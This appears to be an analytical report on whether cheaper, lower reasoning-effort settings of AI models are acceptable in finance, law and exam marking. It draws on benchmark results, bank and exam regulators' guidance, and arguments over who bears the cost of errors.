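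Paying for a more expensive model sometimes adds very little accuracy. In AIMultiple's *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance*, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash answered 87.4% of 238 hard questions correctly for $0.84 in total, while the larger Qwen3.8 Max scored 88.2% for $8.53. That is two more correct answers for $7.69, so by the break-even rule the larger model is worth it if an error costs more than about $3.84. An error in a valuation could easily cost more than that, but the two-question difference could be due to chance. Model ML, which sells AI tools to finance firms, reports that in its own test Gemini 3.8 Flash came within a point of GPT-6 Astra on analytical finance at 86% lower cost.

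Finding the right passage can matter more than the choice of model, and extra reasoning can't make up for a page that the search missed. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company filings, tested GPT-5 with five search methods. On questions about details in a single document, GPT-5's accuracy was 8.2% with the worst method and 26.2% with the best.

Accuracy tends to fall as the input gets longer, so giving the model the whole document isn't a simple fix. On one set of long documents, Duan and colleagues found that Jev got 93.5% of questions right when the text was 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long, but 74.5% at around 20,000. The text-writing models in the comparison also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens, and an annual report can be several times longer than that.

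A firm that wants to test effort levels on its own filings could borrow the design of *Show Your Work* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn from 90 recent filings by 45 large US companies. Each question comes with the page that should hold the answer, the page next to it, and a random page. For 125 of the questions, the correct response is "not found". An answer counts as correct only if its evidence also passes an automatic check. The benchmark separately counts wrong figures that pass every check, which are the errors an analyst is least likely to catch. If a cheaper setting leaves accuracy unchanged but produces more of these errors, the analyst needs more time to check the answers.

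### Professional questions and personal advice

Advice rarely has a single right answer that software can look up, so *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses questions and marking schemes written by 182 finance and legal professionals. The benchmark has 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, based on the experts' own work or on questions clients ask them. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or irrelevant content.

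The score is roughly the points earned divided by the positive points available. Suppose a question about retirement savings has three criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and an 8-point penalty for recommending an unsuitable product. An answer that meets the first two criteria but recommends such a product scores (10 + 6 − 8) ÷ 20, or 0.4. Most answers are partly right, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the answers are right, and some partly right answers could still do serious harm.

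In November 2025, the best models scored 0.51 on finance and 0.50 on law. On the hardest half of the tasks, the top scores were 0.39 and 0.37. Akyürek and colleagues found that models often made wrong judgements, or reached the right conclusion without showing enough of their reasoning. They ran the leading models at high effort, except that if four attempts at a task had failed, the fifth ran at low effort.

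The top scores have since risen by about nine points in finance and eleven in law, in roughly a year. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led the full finance set with 59.5 out of 100 in October 2026, according to Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard. It also leads Scale Labs' *PRBench Legal* with 61.2, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 58.8.

However, a newer model at a higher setting doesn't always do better. On the legal tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.1 at xhigh, while the much older GPT-5 scores 49.0 at high. The leaderboard lists most models at only one effort level, so it can't show how much effort contributes. An automated grader also marks the answers, so part of the difference could come from the answer style it rewards.

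Even at maximum effort, models fall well short of dependable professional work on some tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 tax assignments, including individual returns and estates, with 1,789 client files to read. Agents have to find issues the client may have overlooked, and an attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of attempts at its max setting, while GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8% at max. A tax adviser would still need to check nearly all of this work, and an ordinary taxpayer wouldn't know which results to trust.

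### What supervisors expect of a bank's models

Banks relied on statistical models long before language models appeared, and supervisors have well-developed expectations for managing them. In the United States, the main guidance from 2011 until April 2026 was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced it. The new guidance describes several kinds of check:

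- Validation tests whether a model performs as expected and identifies its limits, normally before the bank first uses it.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what actually happened, such as which borrowers repaid.
- Monitoring looks for a decline in performance as customers, products or markets change.
- "Effective challenge" means critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force changes.

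These principles also apply to models that a bank buys, even if the vendor won't reveal the code or training data. A bank should check models more thoroughly when they affect larger portfolios or more important decisions. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to cover. It therefore covers a conventional fraud model but not a reasoning model doing the same job. A decision model is harder to classify because it produces numerical estimates but may be built from a language model. Banks must use their own risk management to decide on suitable controls for excluded systems. The agencies plan to ask for views on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management*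 (2026), which also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

Some of this gap has since closed. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems used in credit, payments and fraud detection. The OCC (2026) framework bases the strength of controls on the possible consequences of a failure, the system's independence and the amount of human oversight, more than on technical sophistication. For example, a simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

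By the same logic, a bank shouldn't choose a low effort setting for a credit decision just because the task looks simple. Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the OCC's framework is an aid for examiners and sets no new expectations for banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own examiner playbook, with questions, documents and risk tiers.

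The closest British counterpart is the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It sets out principles for identifying, governing, developing and independently validating models at banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it can cover text-generating systems more easily than the US guidance can.

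### Explaining a refusal

A lender may also have to explain its decision. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives refused applicants a right to the specific main reasons for the refusal. Telling them that their score was too low isn't enough. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision, and the EU AI Act adds separate duties for credit scoring.

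Because of these duties, the effort setting matters even when it doesn't change the decision. Suppose a model refuses an applicant at both low and high effort, but gives short employment history as the main reason at one level and high debt at the other. A test that counts only correct decisions would show no difference. But an applicant who is told the reason was debt might spend a year paying it off when the real reason was short employment history.

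The lender also can't simply copy a reason from the model's reasoning text. A plausible account of the work is weak evidence of what the model did, as the work of Mobini and colleagues on references suggests. A lender can test a stated reason by changing that fact in the file and running the model again. If the lender lowers the applicant's debt to a normal level and the model still refuses the loan, debt probably wasn't the deciding factor. Doing this several times for each refusal adds to the compute bill but is still likely to cost less than a complaint.

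### Does a change of effort change the model?

In a narrow technical sense, changing the effort setting doesn't change the model, because its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. The US guidance excludes reasoning models and doesn't mention effort settings, so a bank won't find a direct answer there.

A bank approves a system because of the decisions it produces, and changing the reasoning effort can change those decisions. Chen and Wang recommend treating an increase in effort as "a configuration change that requires downstream validation", not as an automatic improvement. In their trading tests, more reasoning changed which stocks the program bought and in one case made the returns worse. A bank should therefore retest whenever it raises or lowers effort.

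How much retesting a bank needs can depend on how it uses the model. If the model only summarises documents for staff, comparing a few dozen summaries at both settings may be enough. For credit decisions, the bank should rerun a large sample of past applications and compare the errors, the reasons given and the number of files that go to a person. For fraud screening, it also has to measure the false positive rate at the threshold it uses and the share of answers that arrive on time.

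Upgrading a model can also change how much it reasons, without the bank intending it, if the new version has a different default effort level. Recording the exact model version and effort level with every decision would help the bank notice the change and find the affected customers if something goes wrong.

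## Can exams and teaching rely on cheaper reasoning?

Lower reasoning settings seem reasonable for marking answers against an official solution, because extra reasoning often barely changes the average result. Less evidence supports using them for essays or tutoring. Even when average accuracy stays the same, changing the setting can move individual candidates across a pass mark.

| Task | Who an error harms | Is there an appeal? | Could a learner spot it? |
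|---|---|---|---|
| Marking an exam | One candidate, or many if the fault is systematic | Usually, within a deadline | Sometimes, with the script and mark scheme |
| Setting questions | Everyone who sits the paper | The board can adjust marks but can't give back lost time | Often, if the question is impossible |
| Tutoring | The learner | No formal route | Rarely, because the subject is new to them |
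| Everyday feedback | The learner who acts on it | They can ask the teacher | Sometimes, by checking their notes |

A candidate who fails unexpectedly has a strong reason to question the mark, but a learner whose tutor explains a rule wrongly may not find out until they lose marks for it in the exam.

### Marking mathematical proofs

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested whether more reasoning makes a model better at marking proofs. Each model read an Olympiad-style problem, a correct solution and a proof written by an AI system, then scored the proof. Human experts had already marked the proofs out of 7. Grayzel treated 6 or 7 as a pass and counted how often the model and the human agreed on whether a proof passed.

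On 200 proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the human grades was 0.840 at both its default setting and high reasoning. High reasoning used about 10,400 reasoning tokens per proof, compared with about 2,400 at the default, and the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61.

GPT-OSS-120B, a much cheaper model, did need the reasoning. On a separate set of 200 proofs, its agreement rose from 0.72 at minimal effort to 0.84 at xhigh. Most proofs deserved to fail, so failing every proof in the main sample would have scored 0.715. At minimal effort, GPT-OSS may therefore have been barely better than a marker that failed everything. At xhigh, it cost about $0.0016 per proof. Even if minimal effort were free, the extra reasoning would be worth paying for if a wrong decision cost more than about 1.3 cents.

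The small model at full effort was also better value than the large one. On the main 200 proofs, GPT-OSS averaged 0.851 over four runs, and the original run cost about 32 cents.

### Why ten changed decisions matter

Ten of Gemini's 200 decisions changed between the two settings. Since overall agreement stayed the same, five must have moved towards the human grade and five away from it. At that rate, 500 results would change in an exam with 10,000 candidates. Using the higher setting would correct 250 of them and introduce errors in the other 250.

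The board's accuracy figures would look the same, but each candidate gets only one result. Correcting one candidate's mark doesn't help another who is wrongly failed and loses a university place.

Grayzel ran Gemini only once at each setting, so the changes may be due to chance rather than the extra reasoning. The cheaper models' agreement typically varied by one to two points between identical runs. If chance explains the changes, a borderline result depends partly on which run the board used. The board should fix the setting and the number of runs before it sees any results, and have a rule for appeals. Otherwise, candidates who ask for another run get an extra chance to pass.

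Comparing Gemini's grades at its default and high settings would find only a few of its errors. At the default setting, Gemini disagreed with the human grade on 32 proofs. The high setting changed five of those decisions and left the other 27 unchanged.

Combining different models gives the board some control over which errors it makes. Grayzel had three cheap models mark 1,000 proofs, of which the human experts had passed 341:

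- If all three models must agree on a pass, 45 proofs pass that should fail, and 76 fail that should pass.
- If two of the three are enough, about 107 pass that should fail, and about 30 fail that should pass.

The totals are similar. A licensing exam for surgeons might use the first rule, while a school exam that decides which students can continue a subject might use the second.

### Marking short answers

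*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026), a study from the education non-profit Khan Academy, tested effort levels on 900 conversations in which real high-school students explained their mathematics to an AI assistant. Five models were used to score whether each student had met each of two or three criteria. Three trained people judged the same criteria, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

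The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Each call to the model marks one criterion.

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Cost per 1,000 calls, lowest → high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.742 | $0.27 → $0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756 | 0.705 | 0.752 | 0.763 | $0.95 → $1.85 |
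| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.763 | $3.22 → $6.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.771 | $0.67 → $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 0.794 | 0.788 | 0.793 | $3.88 → $4.13 |

Across all the models, more reasoning brought a small but statistically clear gain, but no single increase in effort did. The two smallest models did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. GPT-5.4 got nearly all its benefit from the first step. Temperature mattered more than effort for Nano, whose agreement was 0.564 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1.

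The human markers also disagreed with each other, with agreement ranging from 0.66 to 0.91 depending on the criterion. These figures aren't directly comparable with the models' scores, because Frohn compared each model with the majority judgement of three people, which is steadier than any one person's.

With little or no reasoning, the models were more consistent than accurate. When a model marked the same work several times, agreement between its marks ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. Taking the majority of seven markings barely improved accuracy, because the model usually repeated its mistakes. An exam board that checked a low-reasoning setting by running it twice would mostly learn that the setting is consistent.

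At these prices, marking an exam with 10,000 candidates and 20 criteria each would cost $54 with Nano without reasoning and $776 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. The difference is about seven cents per candidate. That is a small price for better agreement if the exam decides who gets a qualification, but a school that marks short quizzes every day could reasonably choose Nano.

### When a marker needs to reason

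Models seem to need much less reasoning to mark exams when they have an official answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort to mark answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Changing the effort level changed the average mark by at most 0.6% of full marks. More expensive models gave almost the same marks.

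When Lin removed the detailed marking criteria from 12 questions but kept the official answers, the markers agreed about as well as before. Without the official answers, their reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628, they marked more generously, and reasoning effort made a difference again. Grayzel's models also had a correct solution to compare with. Grayzel cites work by Naik and colleagues in which cheap models without a correct solution were about 10% less accurate than leading models.

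Higher effort made repeat marking more consistent. When Luna marked the same answer again, its marks typically varied by 8% of full marks at low effort and 3.8% at high effort. Replacing the two most expensive markers in the main panel with the two cheapest changed the panel's average mark by only 1.9% of full marks per answer, but the largest change was 16.7%, or about four marks on a 25-mark question.

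Lin's test had no human markers, and AI models wrote the answers. Real students make stranger mistakes and may be right in ways the official answer doesn't cover.

### Marking essays

Essays rarely have one official answer, so results from proofs and short answers may not apply to them. On six of Lin's questions, mostly free writing with little or no marking guidance, the models gave nearly every answer the same mark. This made the models look consistent, but they hardly distinguished good answers from weaker ones.

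Researchers usually measure essay marking with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large differences in marks more heavily than small ones. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), a value above 0.70 is generally acceptable for automated marking, and a value above 0.80 is strong. Several tests of mostly older models fell well short:

- *S-GRADES* (2026) found average agreement of about 0.42 to 0.43 on essays and 0.34 to 0.43 on short answers.
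- On university essays, *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found agreement of −0.04 to 0.02, which is no better than chance. Three runs of the same model also agreed only weakly with one another.
- Yoshida (2025), whose work Frohn cites, found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini stayed below 0.55 on essays by English learners. They did worse than GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning training, partly because they marked too generously.

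Prompting a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably help either. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) found no clear difference between a plain prompt and one with examples and step-by-step reasoning. An exam board shouldn't lower reasoning effort on essays because doing so made no difference on short answers, nor should it assume that raising effort will fix poor agreement.

### How small errors add up near a pass mark

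Every exam mark contains some error. In exam statistics, reliability has a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this discussion: it is the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between candidates. The rest is error, which gives the standard error of measurement, the typical gap between a candidate's mark and the mark they deserve:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

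SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely candidates' marks are spread. With a reliability of 0.90, the error is √0.10, or 0.32 standard deviations. If reliability falls to 0.85, the error rises to √0.15, or 0.39.

Suppose 10,000 candidates sit an exam with a pass mark of 50. The average is also 50, the standard deviation is 10 marks, and both marks and errors follow a bell curve.

| | Reliability 0.90 | Reliability 0.85 |
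|---|---|---|
| Standard error of measurement | 3.2 marks | 3.9 marks |
| Candidates within one standard error of the pass mark | about 2,480 | about 3,010 |
| Candidates on the wrong side of it | about 1,020 | about 1,270 |
| Chance that a candidate who deserves 54 fails | 10% | 15% |

The fall in reliability puts about 240 more candidates on the wrong side of the pass mark, and roughly half of them fail when they should pass. If the board has people re-mark every script within one standard error of the pass mark, they will have about 530 more scripts to re-mark. At $5 each, that adds about $2,650, more than twice the $1,224 it would cost to mark the whole exam at the most expensive setting Frohn tested.

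Lowering effort might reduce reliability by less than this. Suppose the exam has 20 equally weighted questions and a reliability of 0.90 when Luna marks it at high effort. If Luna's marks vary as they did in Lin's test and do so independently for each question, switching to low effort would lower reliability to about 0.88. The candidate who deserves 54 would have a 13% chance of failing instead of 10%. The effect would be larger if a single essay decided the whole mark, because there would be no other questions to offset an error in its mark.

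In *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, JoonHo Lee (2026) traces the common recommendation that reliability be at least 0.90 for applied decisions to the psychometrician Jum Nunnally. Lee also stresses that reliability is a property of one sitting of a test, not of the test itself. An exam board therefore can't assume that last year's figure still holds if it came from different candidates marked at a different effort level.

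### What exam regulators allow

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. Ofqual revised this policy paper in July 2026. The rule did not change, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice for teachers of deaf children.

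A higher effort setting wouldn't allow AI to mark learners' work alone. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* points out that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. Exam boards can still use AI to check human marking, which Ofqual encourages them to explore.

High agreement with human markers wouldn't be enough for Ofqual to change its position. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 working paper for Ofqual, Williamson argues that an exam board also needs evidence that the marks reflect what the exam is meant to test and are fair to different groups of students. The board needs this evidence for the particular qualification, and more of it when AI has more influence on the result.

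The e-Assessment Association makes the opposing case in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. Human markers get tired and drift from the standard, so the trade body thinks the right question is whether AI can make the whole process fairer. It describes a project in which AI marks agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, and answers the AI marked with low confidence went to people. That supports using AI alongside examiners, but gives little guidance on how to handle the marks that disagreed.

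Having a person approve every AI mark doesn't fully solve the problem. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed work with a deliberately wrong mark. Some were told a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI corrected it less, and their final marks were 22% further from the right one. Both groups corrected overly generous marks equally well.

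An examiner who marks without seeing the AI's mark avoids this influence but takes as long as before. Two minutes of a person's time costs about $1.12 at the mean US wage, while even the most expensive setting in Frohn's test costs about 12 cents for 20 criteria. If someone properly checks every script, lowering the model's effort saves very little.

University students in England and Wales generally can't ask the independent adjudicator to overrule an expert's academic judgement, but Wonkhe argues that they may be able to challenge whether an expert made a judgement at all. A university that lets staff approve AI marks without properly reading the work could therefore lose its protection against appeals over marks.

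### How New Zealand marks its writing test

New Zealand has gone further than England. In May 2025, the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) used an automated tool to mark a writing test taken by more than 55,000 students. Students got their results three and a half weeks earlier than the year before, according to NZQA's *Embracing AI in student assessments* (2025).

1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025) reported that an earlier trial on the work of 36,000 learners found 80% agreement, the same as for human markers. NZQA also cites 87% agreement when people check end-of-year exams and 75% when they moderate school assessments, so "as good as a human" is a vague standard unless the board says which human process it means.

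NZQA used human markers where errors were most likely to matter. They re-marked work within 1.5 score points of the pass boundary, without seeing the tool's score. They also marked every response the tool flagged as low-confidence. If either of a student's two pieces met these criteria, they marked both. They marked 20,128 responses in all, and their mark was to prevail where it differed from the tool's.

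The tool learned from human marks and doesn't appear to be a general reasoning model with an effort setting, so its deployment can't show what lower effort would do. The procedure used to check it would still suit such a model. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* reports that NZQA used its own model for the May 2026 test after commissioning independent reviews.

In Massachusetts, a technical problem caused AI to mis-score about 1,400 of 750,000 state test essays in 2025, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). One essay's score rose from zero to six out of seven after a teacher noticed that the marks looked wrong. An exam board that re-marks only scripts near a grade boundary could miss an error like that, so it should also re-mark a random sample.

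### Setting questions and mark schemes

A flawed question affects everyone who sits the exam. Booth (2026) reported in *Pearson rebuked over A-level maths paper failures* that Ofqual had rebuked the exam board Pearson for preventable failures in a 2025 A-level maths paper taken by tens of thousands of students. Booth does not suggest that AI was to blame, but a flawed AI-written question could cause the same kind of harm.

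Saving compute makes little sense here. Even if reasoning cost $5 for each of 20 questions, the total would be $100, or a fifth of a cent for each of 50,000 candidates. The board could run the model at high effort to draft the questions, solve each one independently and look for other valid answers before its examiners review the paper.

The same applies to the mark scheme. Lin ran a leading model once at xhigh effort to extract the questions and marking guidance from the exam papers, then used cheaper models for the repeated marking. An error in an official answer would affect the marking of every script, and marking at higher effort might not catch it.

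### Tutoring and everyday feedback

Models' exam results give some idea of how often a tutor might mislead a learner. In Lin's study, Luna's own answers earned 79.0% of the available marks at low effort and 93.4% at high effort, a reduction of more than two thirds in lost marks. Sonnet 5's answers did not improve with effort. A tutoring company that uses a small model could therefore give learners noticeably worse answers by choosing the low setting, though a different model's answers might be no worse at that setting.

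These figures cover only answers to exam questions. A tutor also has to work out what the learner has misunderstood and decide how much help to give, and more reasoning may not improve those judgments as much.

Asking an AI tutor the same question again is a weak check on its answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers were more likely to match each other with reasoning on. A learner who gets the same wrong answer twice may take the repetition as confirmation, whereas two different answers would at least show that something is wrong.

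For tutoring, it seems sensible to use higher reasoning effort for new explanations and worked solutions unless the company's own tests show no benefit. For set exercises, the AI tutor can compare its answer with one that a teacher has already checked. This comparison takes almost no compute and helps with the learner's main difficulty, not knowing the subject well enough to notice a mistake.

Everyday feedback can usually run on a setting that uses less compute. If a model wrongly tells a student that a practice answer lacks a step, the student loses a few minutes and can ask the teacher. Mistakes matter more if the school later counts those practice marks toward a final grade, so a setting that was good enough for practice then needs the same checks as an exam marker.

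## Should reliability come first in these domains?

When a system decides something important about a person, reliability should usually come before compute savings, but this doesn't mean running every question at maximum effort. The argument for putting reliability first goes like this:

1. Errors in exams, law and finance are serious and hard to undo.
2. The people harmed did not choose the effort setting.
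3. Compute is cheap compared with the harm.
4. Efficiency should therefore give way to reliability.

Some of the support for putting reliability first comes from researchers who work on shortening reasoning. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, test rules for early exit and conclude that "where a wrong answer is costly, full reasoning should remain available." *TERMINATOR* (2026), which presents another early-exit method, warns of "over-confidence and premature conclusions" where errors have significant consequences. Zellinger and Thomson go further and recommend the most powerful available model for most meaningful work.

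These statements are narrower than the full argument. Dong and colleagues ask only that full reasoning stay available, and the others don't discuss exams or loans. In *Efficient Inference for Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider written reasoning worth the extra computation in legal work, where people must be able to check how a model reached its conclusion. They think efficiency often matters more in automated trading.

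### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is true of some tasks in each domain, but not all. A client usually can't reopen a signed settlement, and a borrower who is wrongly refused a loan may lose the house before another lender approves one. But law firms also sort emails and banks also summarise meetings, and errors in those tasks may waste only a few minutes.

The second premise is mostly true. A candidate or loan applicant rarely knows that an effort setting exists. Dong and colleagues point out that an answer spoiled by early exit looks like any other, and the operator can't identify it without also running the full reasoning that early exit was meant to avoid. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) raises a similar worry about compressed answers, that "users may not realize a substitution has occurred". A client who knowingly picks a cheaper legal service is in a different position,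 provided the firm explains how the lower price affects the error rate and doesn't just call the setting "medium".

The third premise is true of a single answer, since even maximum effort often costs only a few dollars. But the break-even rule depends on the cost per error prevented, and extra compute may prevent none. Barazandeh and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 another 1,200 simulated decisions. It chose the best final action in 668 with reasoning on and in 74 with reasoning off. Raising effort from medium to high brought no detectable improvement. High effort cost only a fiftieth of a cent more per decision than low effort, but the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% to 91.1%.

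### Who saves and who is harmed

The strongest argument for putting reliability first is that the operator keeps the savings while other people bear the harm from many of the errors. Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications and saves 20 cents on each by lowering the model's reasoning effort. The error rate rises by one percentage point, and half of the new errors are wrongful refusals. The lender saves $20,000, and 500 people are wrongly refused a loan. If each refusal costs the applicant $1,000, their losses total $500,000.

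One test of fairness is whether informed applicants would accept the change before they knew how their own files would turn out. Even if the lender passed on the whole saving, few people would accept 20 cents for a 0.5% chance of losing $1,000, which is an average loss of $5. If errors rose so little that the average loss was only 5 cents, accepting the saving would be reasonable. Fairness is therefore a reason to reject savings that bring large or unknown losses, but not all savings.

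The risk is also unlikely to be equal for everyone. Less reasoning tends to do most damage on hard cases, which in lending might mean applicants with several part-time jobs or income from abroad. *When2Think* (2026) uses the term "efficiency tax" for the loss that occurs when a method saves tokens by removing reasoning that harder problems still need. On a set of competition mathematics problems, two earlier methods reduced token use but lowered accuracy by 10.0 and 1.3 points. The paper's own method used 27.9% fewer tokens than the original model and raised accuracy from 46% to 56%, so the loss is avoidable, at least in mathematics. A lender can check for it by measuring error rates separately for applicants with ordinary and unusual files, as well as overall.

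### What the EU AI Act singles out

The EU AI Act, as published in 2024, also classifies some uses in these domains as high-risk. Annex III lists these uses by what the system does, so it covers only part of each domain.

| Domain | Uses on the high-risk list | Related uses that the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, deciding what level of education someone can access, detecting cheating in tests | A tutor that explains a topic without evaluating the learner |
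| Credit and insurance | Assessing a person's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Fraud detection, loans to companies, stock trading |
| Justice | Helping a court research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution | A law firm's own research and advice |

The list covers evaluation used to steer someone's learning, so it could include a tutoring system that tests pupils and chooses their next lesson. But the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless they profile people. A tool that sorts incoming court documents might be exempt, but a credit-scoring system almost certainly wouldn't be.

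Article 15 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a maximum error rate or require any particular amount of reasoning. But if a provider measures accuracy at high reasoning effort and a bank then runs the system at low effort, the stated figure no longer describes the system as the bank uses it.

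These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and delayed the rules for Annex III uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, so an exam board can't yet look up what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice.

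The law supports the view that these decisions deserve extra protection, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly bought time.

### Pricing each task separately

A rival position is that operators should decide task by task. Much of the work in law, finance and education is routine, so putting reliability first across a whole domain would mean spending money where errors do little harm. Some evidence suggests that routine answers can be much shorter. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a training method that cut a small model's average answer from 4,401 tokens to 935 across four tests, including the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Average accuracy rose by one point. A second method cut the average to 1,179 tokens but lowered accuracy by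 1.9 points. Accuracy could have fallen on one of the four tests even where the average rose, and the LSAT tests reasoning rather than legal work.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, turn this position into a rule. With a limited budget, each task's priority for extra compute is:

priority = harm if the answer is wrong × increase in the chance of success from extra compute

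Suppose more reasoning lowers the chance of a $5,000 error in a contract by one percentage point, and the chance of a $500 error in a case summary by 20 points. The extra reasoning is worth $50 on the contract and $100 on the summary. If it costs the same for both, the summary should get it first, even though a contract error would do more harm.

The researchers couldn't reliably predict how much a task would benefit from more computation, so their working system ranks tasks only by the harm a failure would cause. In a test on 300 software repairs, it raised success on the most consequential ones from 19.4% under random allocation to 51.1% with the same budget, without changing overall accuracy. Harm had almost no correlation with difficulty, and none of five reasoning models reliably used more computation on the tasks where failure would matter most. An operator therefore can't rely on a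 model's own estimate of difficulty to decide how much computation each question gets.

A small language model used each task's description to estimate the harm. It identified 39 of the 44 most consequential repairs and rated none of them as low-harm, but more than half of the tasks it put in the top group didn't belong there. On a set of financial questions, it found only six of the ten most consequential. A bank would need to test such a predictor on its own work before using it to choose effort levels.

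Someone who puts reliability first can accept most of this. The disagreement is about whose losses to include in the price. A lender that prices each task separately and counts an applicant's $1,000 loss in full will often choose the higher setting for credit decisions anyway. If it counts only its own losses, it will direct compute toward preventing the errors that hurt it.

### Paying for checks instead of reasoning

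The other rival position is that reliability comes mainly from good sources, checking and human review, so operators should put the saved compute into these. *Not Worth Another Token* (2026) studies research agents that save tokens by discarding the less useful material. It recommends combining this method with citation audits and human oversight in fields such as law and education, because the agents may discard contradictory evidence or important caveats. The gains from Parthenon's procedural checks on legal work also support this position.

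The saving buys a lot of automated checking but not much expert time. Answering a very hard question on Claude Fable 5.2 at low effort instead of max saves about $1.54, or $1,540 over 1,000 questions. That pays for 46 hours of work at the mean US wage, or about four and a half hours of a lawyer's time at $349 an hour. If the system flags 50 doubtful answers, a clerk paid the mean wage could spend 55 minutes on each, while the lawyer would have about five. Neither review does much good if most of the wrong answers are among the 950 that nobody reads.

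Shortening a model's source material can be as harmful as reducing its reasoning. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) examines how investment decisions change when a model first summarizes the company disclosures. The summaries could be fluent and plausible but still change the decision, for example by leaving out a caveat. Models rather than human analysts made the decisions, but an analyst who checks an answer only against the summary would miss the caveat too.

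One reason not to cut written reasoning too far is that it can help a reviewer. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) warns that decisions become harder to contest when a system gives no written reasons. But a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. *CoreThink* (2025), which promotes its own alternative, advises against relying on such text alone where the law requires a justification.

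Checking and reasoning can work together, and the case for replacing reasoning with checks depends on the operator paying for the checks. An exam board that lowers its model's reasoning effort without spending the savings on checks makes its marking cheaper but no more reliable.

### Maximum effort or no unmeasured loss?

"Reliability first" can mean two quite different rules:

- **Always use maximum effort** in these domains.
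- **Never accept an unmeasured loss of reliability for savings.** An operator may use a cheaper setting once it has tested the setting on its own kind of cases and knows what it would lose.

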